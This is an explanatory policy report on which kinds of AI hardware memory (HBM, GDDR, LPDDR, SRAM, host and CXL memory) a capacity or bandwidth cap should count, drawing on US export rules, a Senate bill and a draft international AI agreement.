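# Which memory types a memory-based cap on AI computing should count

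## What would a memory cap count, and what memory does an AI computer use?

A memory cap is an agreed limit on the memory of the AI hardware that a party, such as a state or a company, may hold or make. It can limit capacity, which is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes (GB) or terabytes (TB). It can also limit bandwidth, which is how much data the memory delivers each second, in GB/s or TB/s. Either kind of cap needs a rule for which memory counts, because an AI server contains several kinds, and most of them are also used in phones, games machines and office servers.

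The reason to limit memory is that a trained AI model must be held in memory to run. A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training, and the processor reads through them again for each piece of text it produces. A party therefore needs enough memory capacity to load a large model and enough bandwidth to get answers from it quickly. A limit on processing speed, the more familiar way to restrict AI hardware, does not limit capacity or bandwidth. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export controls, AI chips often sit idle because data does not reach them fast enough.

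A memory cap also has practical advantages. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind that the leading AI chips use, separately from the processor and join the two in a later packaging step. According to AI Frontiers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, so an inspector would have few factories to watch. US export policy already uses memory as a measure. The January 2026 licensing rule for chip sales to China, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy analyses in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, limits both processing speed and memory bandwidth.

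### From the processor outward

The memory closest to a processor's arithmetic circuits is SRAM, which is built into the processor itself. Nearly every processor has a small amount to hold data it is about to use. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon per bit. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI processors, relies on SRAM in its Groq 3, a chip for running trained models. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. That is very little room for a language model, so NVIDIA puts 256 chips in a rack to reach 128 GB.

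DRAM, the common form of working memory, is on separate chips outside the processor chip. An accelerator (a processor built or used mainly for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre GPU) normally has one of three kinds of DRAM attached to it. HBM is a vertical stack of DRAM chips packaged beside the processor. Graphics memory, or GDDR, comes in fast single packages that the card's maker solders onto the board around the GPU. Low-power memory, or LPDDR, was first used in phones and laptops and is now also used in some accelerators and servers.

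HBM is fast because it connects to the processor through many wires at once. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count over a thousand wires between a single HBM3E stack and its processor. A circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so the stack has to sit right against the processor's edge, on a special base layer. Two Google researchers, Ma and Patterson (2026), compare HBM with DDR5, the DRAM of ordinary servers, in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. One 48 GB stack of HBM4, the newest generation, delivers 1,638 GB/s, while a 64 GB module of DDR5 delivers 51 GB/s, about a thirty-second as much.

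The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of GDDR7, is a good current example of a product that uses graphics memory. NVIDIA sells it for rendering, 3D graphics and video as well as for AI. A good example for low-power memory is the Mac Studio, a desktop that Apple (2026) announced in August, with up to 512 GB shared by its CPU and GPU. The Mac Studio's largest chip, the M5 Ultra, has a memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s, according to FutureFive's *Apple unveils Mac Studio with M5 chips for AI workloads* (2026).

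Host memory is further from the accelerator. It is the DRAM attached to the server's ordinary processor (CPU). Most servers use DDR5 modules for it, but NVIDIA's newest AI racks use up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR for each Vera CPU, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gives its bandwidth as 1.2 TB/s. An accelerator can use host memory only through the link between the two processors, which is often much slower than the memory itself. The outermost layer is memory outside the server's own board. Compute Express Link (CXL) is a standard that lets processors reach such memory, including pools that several servers share, and the link again limits the speed of access.

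The table gives one current example of each. The fifth column is capacity divided by bandwidth, which is the time the processor would take to read the whole memory once.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | NVIDIA Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds | Caches in nearly all processors |
| HBM | NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds | Scientific simulation |
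| GDDR | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 54 milliseconds | Games, rendering, video |
| LPDDR | Apple M5 Ultra desktop | up to 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 0.4 seconds | Phones, laptops, desktops |
| Host memory | NVIDIA Vera CPU | up to 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s | 1.3 seconds | Any server work |
| CXL pool | DDR5 modules behind a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link | depends on the number of modules | about 64 GB/s each way | 16 seconds per TB | Databases, spare memory for several servers |

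The fifth column runs from microseconds to many seconds, so the choice between capping capacity and capping bandwidth partly determines which memory types matter. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, has 20.7 TB of HBM for the GPUs and up to 54 TB of LPDDR for the CPUs. The CPUs' memory has more than two and a half times the capacity of the GPUs' memory but only about 3% of the bandwidth, some 43 TB/s against 1,400 TB/s. A party that wanted its rack to look small would therefore care a lot about the CPUs' memory under a capacity cap but very little under a bandwidth cap.

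Bandwidth figures are also less settled than capacity figures. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s for the Rubin GPU, but CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* earlier reported 22 TB/s for the same 288 GB of memory. The server edition of the graphics card above has the same 96 GB as the workstation edition, but its bandwidth is 1,597 GB/s instead of 1,792 GB/s, according to NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* datasheet.

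### What the memory holds

The memory that weights need is simpler to calculate. It is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes that store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, according to Patel and Singh's survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At 8 bits it takes 70 GB, and at 4 bits 35 GB. Patel and Singh cite a method that gets down to three or four bits with very little loss of accuracy. A cap in gigabytes therefore does not set a fixed limit on the number of parameters, since the owner can fit more of them by storing each one less precisely.

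The other part grows as the model works. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it needs again whenever it looks back at that token. It keeps them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Patel and Singh give the size for one conversation at 16 bits as

cache in bytes = 2 × L × h × d × n × 2

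where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values), d the length of each key or value, and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, and the last is the two bytes per number. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token: 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens, and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, roughly a long book.

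Designers have found ways to shrink this cache. GPT-3 gave every attention head its own keys and values. Had GPT-3 been able to handle a text of 128,000 tokens, its cache would have taken up 618 GB, compared with 350 GB for its weights. Llama 3 lets groups of heads share keys and values. A newer method from the Chinese company DeepSeek compresses them further and cuts the cache to about a tenth of what GPT-3's design would need.

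The load this puts on memory depends on what the machine is doing. When a user submits a prompt, the model processes all its tokens at once, a phase called prefill. Each weight fetched from memory serves many tokens, so the arithmetic units stay busy. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, and must fetch the weights and the cache again for each token. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 model reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation in decode as in prefill.

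The roofline model is a rule of thumb for finding whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a chip's work. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 17.5 thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second. With 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, it must perform about 910 operations per byte. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts decode for a single user at about two operations per byte of weights, so one user would occupy about 0.2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

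Training looks more like prefill. Ma and Patterson note that both process many tokens at the same time and tend to reach the limits of arithmetic before those of memory. Training still needs a lot of memory capacity, because it has to store pending corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. But a bandwidth cap would generally slow the use of models more than their training. This distinction has become less clear since developers took up reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Patel, Xie and Bennett point out that a huge part of that process consists of generating text, and this part needs as much bandwidth as running a chatbot.

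### How fast one user can get an answer

Since each new token requires one pass through the weights and the cache, memory alone sets a ceiling for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

This example uses the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which reads 70 GB of weights for each token. It leaves out the cache, which is small in a short conversation. The H200 in the first row is the older NVIDIA accelerator that the January 2026 export rule addressed. NVIDIA lists it with 141 GB of HBM and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth.

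| Where the weights sit | Bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| HBM on an H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 69 |
| GDDR7 on an RTX PRO 6000 | 1.8 TB/s | 26 |
| LPDDR in a Mac Studio, M5 Ultra (2026) | 1.2 TB/s | 17 |
| LPDDR in a Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (previous model) | 0.8 TB/s | 12 |
| Host memory over a PCIe 5.0 link | 64 GB/s | 0.9 |

The M3 Ultra's bandwidth, 819 GB/s, comes from the specifications on Apple's *Mac Studio* page. A Rubin GPU would reach about 274.

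People read four or five words a second, so even 12 tokens a second is faster than they read. Slow generation is a more serious handicap for models that reason at length before they answer. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about two and a half minutes at the H200's ceiling, about fourteen minutes at the M3 Ultra's, and three hours at 0.9 tokens a second.

The last row depends more on the link than on the memory behind it. PCIe is the standard connection between a CPU and a plug-in card. In the Vera Rubin machines, NVIDIA replaces it with its own link, which it rates at 1.8 TB/s. Such ratings usually add both directions together. If this one does, the link can read at 0.9 TB/s, which raises the ceiling to about 13 tokens a second, similar to the Apple desktops. Host memory can therefore be nearly useless for this job or quite serviceable, depending on the link, and a definition based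 on the type of memory chip would not distinguish the two cases.

Real machines fall short of the ceiling set by their memory bandwidth, and the fast ones fall further short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements on four NVIDIA GPUs running models of seven to eight billion parameters for one user. The slowest, the L4, achieved about 81% of its rated 300 GB/s, while the fastest, the H100, achieved 27% of its rated 3,350 GB/s. The H100 is rated at eleven times the L4's bandwidth but delivered less than four times as much in this test. These models are small for an H100, and a 70 GB model would probably use more of its bandwidth. Still, a cap that adds up rated bandwidth will overstate the advantage of the fastest memory for some kinds of work.

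The gap is widest for SRAM. It takes 140 Groq chips to hold 70 GB, and their combined bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s gives a theoretical ceiling of 300,000 tokens a second. According to CRN, NVIDIA itself cites rates of up to thousands of tokens a second. When a model is spread over that many chips, the time taken to exchange results and wait for other chips matters more than the time taken to read memory. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decode, therefore treats synchronisation between chips as a constraint alongside bandwidth, capacity and arithmetic.

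### Many users, and models that read only part of themselves

A company serving the public groups requests into batches, so that each weight an accelerator fetches serves every request in the batch. But *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised chips, notes that the accelerator has to store a separate cache for each request.

Suppose 50 people use the same H200, each with a conversation of 4,000 tokens. The weights take 70 GB and the 50 caches about 67 GB more, which nearly fills the chip's 141 GB. Reading all of it takes between 28 and 29 milliseconds, so each person gets at most 35 tokens a second, about half of what one person alone would get. Batching the 50 users together produces about 1,750 tokens a second from the same bandwidth, some 26 times as many as a single user would get. The chip's capacity prevents the operator from adding a fifty-fifth user. A capacity cap therefore restricts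 how many people a commercial service can serve as well as how large a model it can load.

Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. All the experts must stay in memory, because the next token may go through any of them. Mixtral 8×7B, one of the models in Patel and Singh's survey, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. At 8 bits per parameter, the machine has to hold 46.7 GB but reads only 12.9 GB per token. On the M5 Ultra, that limits a single user to about 93 tokens a second, compared with 26 for an ordinary model of the same total size. Part of the gain disappears in a batch, because different users' tokens go through different experts and the machine has to read more of the weights.

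This design suits large, fairly slow memory such as LPDDR. It also pushes buyers of HBM towards more chips than they need for speed. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, a frontier model of this kind needs several GPUs for memory capacity alone, even with only one user.

### Two ways for a definition to go wrong

A cap that counts only HBM would miss the RTX PRO 6000 and the Mac Studio, though either can hold the 70 GB model and run it for one user at a comfortable speed. The amount of uncounted AI memory would probably grow once the cap was in force, because buyers would have a reason to prefer the types that do not count. Patel, Xie and Bennett describe how developers relax their memory-saving techniques, such as storing weights in fewer bits or moving part of the training data structures off the accelerator, as soon as a new generation of chips brings more HBM. Under a cap,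 developers would return to those techniques, including offloading, which moves data to host memory that an HBM-only cap would not count.

The opposite error is to count memory that does no AI work. A cap that counted every chip of a given type would include DDR5 in a bank's servers, LPDDR in phones and GDDR in gaming machines. Declaring and inspecting all of this memory would be a burden. A broad count can also make the cap looser. If negotiators set the ceiling high enough to leave room for a country's ordinary servers, and every gigabyte counts equally, the country can retire old servers and use the freed allowance for HBM, which has over 40 times the bandwidth of DDR5 per gigabyte by Ma and Patterson's figures.

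Any definition based on memory type will misclassify some memory, because owners can change what they use it for. For example, a graphics card with 96 GB of memory can render film scenes during the day and run a language model at night, using the same memory for both.

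## How do existing rules and draft agreements define the memory they limit?

No treaty in force caps AI memory. The nearest texts are a series of US export rules and a draft international agreement from a research institute. The export rules determine which goods a company needs a licence to ship to China and certain other countries. They do not limit how much memory anyone may hold or make, but they define which memory counts, and treaty negotiators could reuse some of that language.

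The texts count memory at different stages of assembly. One US rule applies to memory that a manufacturer has not yet joined to a processor, and another to the finished chip with its memory attached. The draft agreement applies to groups of chips that work together.

### Memory as a separate part

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM to its export control list in December 2024. The new entry, 3A090.c, comes from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A company now needs a licence to ship HBM to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau presumes it will refuse the licence if the buyer has its headquarters in one of those places.

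The entry covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The exporter calculates this density by dividing a stack's bandwidth by its area. If the stack is already inside a package, the exporter uses the package's area instead, so a manufacturer can lower the figure somewhat by making the package larger. According to the bureau, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. It expected the threshold to exclude general consumer-grade DRAM, which manufacturers do not design for such high bandwidth.

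The bureau's entry counts DRAM above the density threshold whether or not it conforms to the HBM standard published by JEDEC, the industry body that sets standards for memory chips. Had the entry referred only to that standard, a manufacturer could have changed a stack slightly and sold it as something else. A treaty would need the same protection, especially since it might have to last through several generations of memory.

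The bureau chose to limit bandwidth density rather than bandwidth because a chip designer can use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. If the limit were 1,000 GB/s per stack, a designer who wanted 4,800 GB/s, the H200's bandwidth, could use eight stacks of 600 GB/s each, and none of them would need a licence. Under a density limit, the designer gains nothing by switching to smaller stacks, because a stack with half the bandwidth and half the area has the same density.

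Bandwidth density works well as a test of whether a part counts, but it cannot be the unit of a cap because adding up the densities of many stacks does not give a meaningful total. It also does not depend on capacity, so a 12 GB stack and a 48 GB stack with the same bandwidth and area are identical under 3A090.c. Negotiators who borrowed this test would still need gigabytes, or gigabytes per second, to measure how much qualifying memory a party has.

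The entry also excludes a package that contains both HBM and a processor if the package's main function is processing. It still covers HBM that a manufacturer has permanently fixed to a control chip if that chip serves only as the memory's interface. Finished AI processors fall under two other entries, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Both use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, together with a measure of processing performance per unit of chip area. Neither measure includes memory.

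This exclusion suits the rule's purpose, which was to slow production of China's own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. The bureau considered existing controls on finished processors sufficient to cover the HBM already inside them. A cap on what a party holds could not copy the exclusion, because most of the HBM in a data centre is inside finished processor packages. The entry is a better model for counting memory at the factory, before it is packaged with a processor.

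The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, an exemption from the licence requirement, shows how such a count might work. It applies only to HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, because the bureau considers denser memory more sensitive. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, not through a distributor, and the exporter must send it straight to the plant that will package it.

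If that plant does not belong to a US or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who compares the number of HBM units inside them with the number sent out. A discrepancy of more than 1% blocks further shipments until the exporter resolves it, and an exporter who cannot do so must report it within 60 days. Treaty inspectors could use much the same bookkeeping to track stacks from the memory factory to the packaging plant.

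Even a rule this narrow covers some memory that has little to do with AI. In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some HBM goes into consumer electronics that raise no concerns about advanced AI, and it adjusted a temporary licence to allow for this.

### The finished chip with its memory

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined memory in a way that still applies after packaging. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider each application to sell a chip to China on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while the Rubin GPU has 19,200 GB/s, almost three times the limit.

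Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between a processor and its DRAM chips, inside and outside the processor's package. The bureau gives HBM as an example of memory inside the package and GDDR as an example outside it. It does not mention LPDDR, which is also DRAM and would count on a plain reading. This definition is close to an attached-DRAM count, which includes all DRAM connected directly to an accelerator, whatever its type. The RTX PRO 6000 graphics card would total 1,792 GB/s and Apple's M5 Ultra about 1,200 GB/s. SRAM adds nothing to the total, even though the SRAM in a single Groq 3 chip delivers 150 TB/s.

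The bureau uses a second term, "interconnect bandwidth", to cover memory that a processor reaches through a link, such as a server's host memory. It means the total data rate in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except connections to other chips in the same package. DRAM at the far end of a link does not count towards total DRAM bandwidth if the link's bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. Every other path to DRAM does count, wherever the DRAM is, so a company cannot leave a path out of both figures.

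But the rule limits only DRAM bandwidth, while the exporter just reports interconnect bandwidth. For example, a processor with 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and another 1,000 GB/s to directly attached LPDDR has 7,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, which is over the limit. If the designer puts the same LPDDR behind a link to a separate CPU, the total falls to 6,000 GB/s and the processor qualifies. If the designer then moves that CPU into the processor's own package, the link no longer counts as interconnect bandwidth. The path to the LPDDR would then have to count as DRAM bandwidth, which would put the processor back over the limit.

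How a rule treats host memory thus depends on where the designer draws the edge of the package, which has little to do with how useful the memory is for AI. A treaty could avoid this by limiting the sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth as well as each one separately. The GAIN AI Act, a US Senate bill, took this approach, with thresholds of 1,400 GB/s for DRAM, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 1,700 GB/s for the sum. The RTX PRO 6000 has no HBM, but its bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s exceeds the DRAM threshold. The bill would have obliged chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence act in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

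The January 2026 rule requires applicants to state a chip's "copackaged DRAM capacity", but it sets no limit on that capacity and, unlike the two bandwidth terms, does not define it. The term would ordinarily mean DRAM in the same package as the processor. The H200 would then have 141 GB and the RTX PRO 6000 would have none, because its 96 GB of GDDR sits on the circuit board. An applicant would therefore count graphics memory when reporting bandwidth but not when reporting capacity, and a treaty that borrowed the rule's terms for both would have the same inconsistency.

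The rule does offer a method for checking such figures. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's TPP, both bandwidth figures and its DRAM capacity. The laboratory can test a sample it picks from each batch. This procedure does not depend on the type of memory, so a laboratory could apply it to a graphics card as easily as to an HBM accelerator.

The biggest difference from a cap is that the 6,500 GB/s limit applies to each chip separately. Two H200s have 9,600 GB/s between them, yet both qualify. A limit per chip also encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it. The rule's only limit on total quantity is based on processing speed. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of the combined TPP that its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The bureau could have written this condition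 in gigabytes or GB/s, which would have made it much more like a memory cap.

### Groups of chips

The draft agreement does add up memory across chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban large AI training runs and put most AI chips under inspection. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would set a threshold for monitoring rather than cap the total. A party could own clusters of any size, as long as those above the threshold were in declared facilities.

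The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s (the NVIDIA accelerator that came before the H200) or more than 1,280 GB of "accelerator memory", the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together over a network.

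An owner who exceeds either limit would have to declare the chips, and an owner of H200s would reach the memory limit first. The H200 counts as having the same processing speed as the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Nine H200s hold 1,269 GB, just under the limit, and ten hold 1,410 GB. An owner of ten would therefore have to declare them, even though their speed counts as that of only ten H100s. Without the memory limit, an owner could keep 16 H200s, with 2,256 GB of memory, outside inspection.

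The draft is not quite consistent about the memory limit. Article V, which obliges parties to move covered clusters into declared facilities, restates the threshold as a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of computing speed, so this restatement omits memory. Ten H200s are therefore a covered cluster under Article II but fall below the threshold in Article V.

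More seriously, the articles that set out and apply this limit do not define "accelerator memory". The table shows how many units of each product an owner would need to exceed 1,280 GB, and what the term would have to include for the product to count.

| Product | Memory in each | Units needed to exceed 1,280 GB | What "accelerator memory" must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB HBM | 17 | HBM |
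| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB HBM | 10 | HBM |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 288 GB HBM | 5 | HBM |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB GDDR | 14 | Graphics memory |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB LPDDR | 3 | Low-power memory shared with a CPU |
| NVIDIA Vera CPU | up to 1.5 TB LPDDR | 1 | Host memory |

If the term covers only HBM, an owner could link any number of Mac Studios without reaching the memory limit. If it covers host memory, a single well-equipped server CPU could put a small machine over the limit. The definition of an AI chip is also open. Scher and colleagues describe AI chips as designed primarily for AI, but say the term may also include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. They leave the precise definition to an annex and describe their numerical thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

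The memory limit hardly matters for the newest accelerators, because they reach the speed limit first. NVIDIA's 8-bit figure gives the Rubin GPU a TPP of about 140,000, or nearly nine H100-equivalents, so two Rubins exceed the speed limit with a combined 576 GB of memory. The H100 has 80 GB of memory for each H100-equivalent of speed, the H200 has 141 GB and the Rubin about 33 GB. The memory limit is based on one product's ratio of memory to speed, which designers have since changed. It therefore mainly affects older accelerators with a lot of memory for their speed, and machines such as the Mac Studio, if those count.

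### Why the draft ranks memory below speed

In their notes to Article II, Scher and colleagues give only one reason for the memory limit, to prevent illicit distributed training, which someone would spread over many small clusters, each below the inspection threshold. Memory probably matters because, in the simplest form of such training, each cluster holds a full copy of the model. A common rule of thumb allows 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training, enough for the weights and the data used to correct them. At that rate, 1,280 GB holds a model of 80 billion parameters. Sixteen H200s, which the speed limit alone would allow, could hold one of 141 billion.

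The limit makes this kind of evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. An owner could split the model between clusters, store its numbers less precisely or offload part of the training data structures to host memory. Offloading would be especially attractive if "accelerator memory" turned out to exclude host memory.

The same notes rank memory, including HBM, below operations per second in importance for training. The reason is that the treaty's central limit is on total operations. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². A cluster's speed directly determines how long a secret run would take to reach these totals, while its memory has no such simple relation to them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.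 In the notes to Article V, they justify the figure of 16 H100s by these times, by the cost of the chips (about $500,000 in 2025), which few individuals could afford, and by the difficulty of finding smaller clusters. They give no separate justification there for 1,280 GB of memory.

This ranking follows from the treaty's purpose, which is to stop new training while letting people keep using existing models. A treaty meant to limit how many people or automated agents a model can serve would have good reason to reverse the ranking, since memory is usually the tighter limit on serving. Reinforcement learning makes the two purposes harder to separate.

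The draft refers to memory in two other places, once as HBM and once as memory bandwidth. Article VI would require monitoring of factories that make HBM, as well as those that make processors. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies make HBM, and they expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. Article VII would let the treaty's technical body restrict the memory bandwidth of installed chips, as one of several ways to tell permitted use of a model from banned training. On its own, that restriction seems poorly suited to the task, since it would generally slow permitted use more than banned training.

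The draft refers to HBM at the factory, "accelerator memory" in the cluster and memory bandwidth during operation. These need not be the same quantity, because inspectors see different things at each stage. But if a party declared 10 TB of HBM leaving its factories and 15 TB of accelerator memory in its data centres, it might be hiding something or it might own many graphics cards without HBM. Inspectors could not tell which without a rule for converting one figure into the other.

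### What a count of speed leaves open

The latest US rule adds up the speed of computing resources across whole data centres, but not their memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies, among others, from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

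Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the covered items, which include the processors in the 3A090 group but not 3A090.c, so the rule does not cover HBM as a separate part.

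Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two chips count equally because they have the same speed. The table gives the largest number of each chip that stays within the threshold and their total memory. The Rubin row again uses the 8-bit figure.

| Chip | Number within 12 million TPP | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth |
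|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 61 TB | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 758 | 107 TB | 3,600 TB/s |
| Rubin GPU | 85 | 24 TB | 1,600 TB/s |

With the same TPP, an operator using H200s could have over four times the memory capacity and more than twice the bandwidth of one using Rubins. The older H200s would probably be the better choice for generating text under this threshold, though they would need far more space, power and networking. A limit on processing speed therefore cannot substitute for a memory cap, even when every chip uses HBM.

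The rule's threshold applies to linked data centres as well as to single ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as separate sites whose network connections let them operate as one pooled resource. An operator therefore cannot escape the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings. A memory cap that applied to each site would need a similar provision, or owners could avoid it by splitting their memory between sites.

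The other provision can bring chips already in a foreign data centre under the rule if the operator later starts to provide the restricted kind of access. Data centres that provided that access before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, is exempt if the bureau receives the required information. A rule based on use could also deal with graphics cards that alternate between rendering and AI work. But it requires much more knowledge of the owner's activities, and an inspector can count the memory packages on a board more easily than monitor their use.

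## Is it enough to count only high-bandwidth memory?

The narrowest workable cap would count only high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It would exclude phones, laptops, games consoles and most office servers, yet cover nearly all the accelerators that AI companies buy for their largest data centres. Wang's December 2024 article, *Export Controls and HBM*, lists NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Tesla, Microsoft and Huawei among the companies whose leading AI chips use HBM. By February 2026, every major AI chip maker used it, according to AI Frontiers, although some also sell chips without it, such as NVIDIA's Groq 3.

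Few companies handle HBM on its way to a data centre, so inspectors could compare their records. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that three memory makers account for 97% of wafer production. They sell mostly to four chip designers. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used 92% of the world's HBM in 2025, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that The Wire China reports. Another company then joins the stacks to the processors. Wang puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of capacity for the main packaging method at about 90% in 2024.

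The small number of makers is a weaker argument for counting only HBM than it seems, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also control around 90% of the market for all DRAM, according to The Wire China. Inspectors at the same companies could therefore count graphics memory or server memory too. HBM stands out because nearly all of it goes to a handful of chip designers, whereas ordinary DRAM goes into televisions, phones and computers all over the world. Households own very little HBM. It first appeared in a gaming GPU, AMD's Fiji, in 2015, but NVIDIA put it in a data-centre GPU the following year, and the AI industry has since taken most of the supply.

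This concentration may not last. Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, according to an estimate Wang cites, and most of that came from Samsung. AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese makers would produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 H100-class AI chips, though it called its estimates highly uncertain. By November 2026 ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, had begun trial production of HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. CXMT expected to start mass production by the end of the year, but too many of its chips were still defective. A cap could put inspectors in CXMT's factories if China signed it, but would otherwise miss a growing share of the world's HBM.

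### Telling HBM from other memory

A treaty could define HBM by its name, by a published standard or by a measurement. Manufacturers can easily change a name, and although a standard is more exact, newer products can exceed its specifications. JEDEC published its HBM4 standard in April 2025, and StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025) gives the top speed as 2 TB/s per stack. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU gets its 19.2 TB/s from eight HBM4 stacks, or 2.4 TB/s each. If a treaty counted only memory that conformed to the standard as first published, an owner could argue that the fastest HBM on the market did not qualify.

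The US export rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* describes an older-generation stack with a bandwidth of 410 GB/s and a footprint of at most 11 by 10 mm. Its bandwidth density is therefore at least 410/110, or about 3.7 GB/s per square millimetre.

Micron rates its newer HBM3E stack, which measures 11 by 11 mm, at over 1,200 GB/s. Its GDDR7 package measures 12 by 14 mm and delivers 128 GB/s, though Wccftech lists speeds of up to 192 GB/s per package for GDDR7 in general. The low-power figures come from Micron's *LPDDR5X SDRAM* data sheet (2025), which covers packages with 64 or 32 data lines, each carrying about 8.5 gigabits per second.

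| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Density, GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 GB/s | 121 mm² | 9.9 |
| HBM2E stack | 410 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7 |
| GDDR7 package, top of the listed range | 192 GB/s | 168 mm² | 1.1 |
| GDDR7 package, Micron | 128 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.76 |
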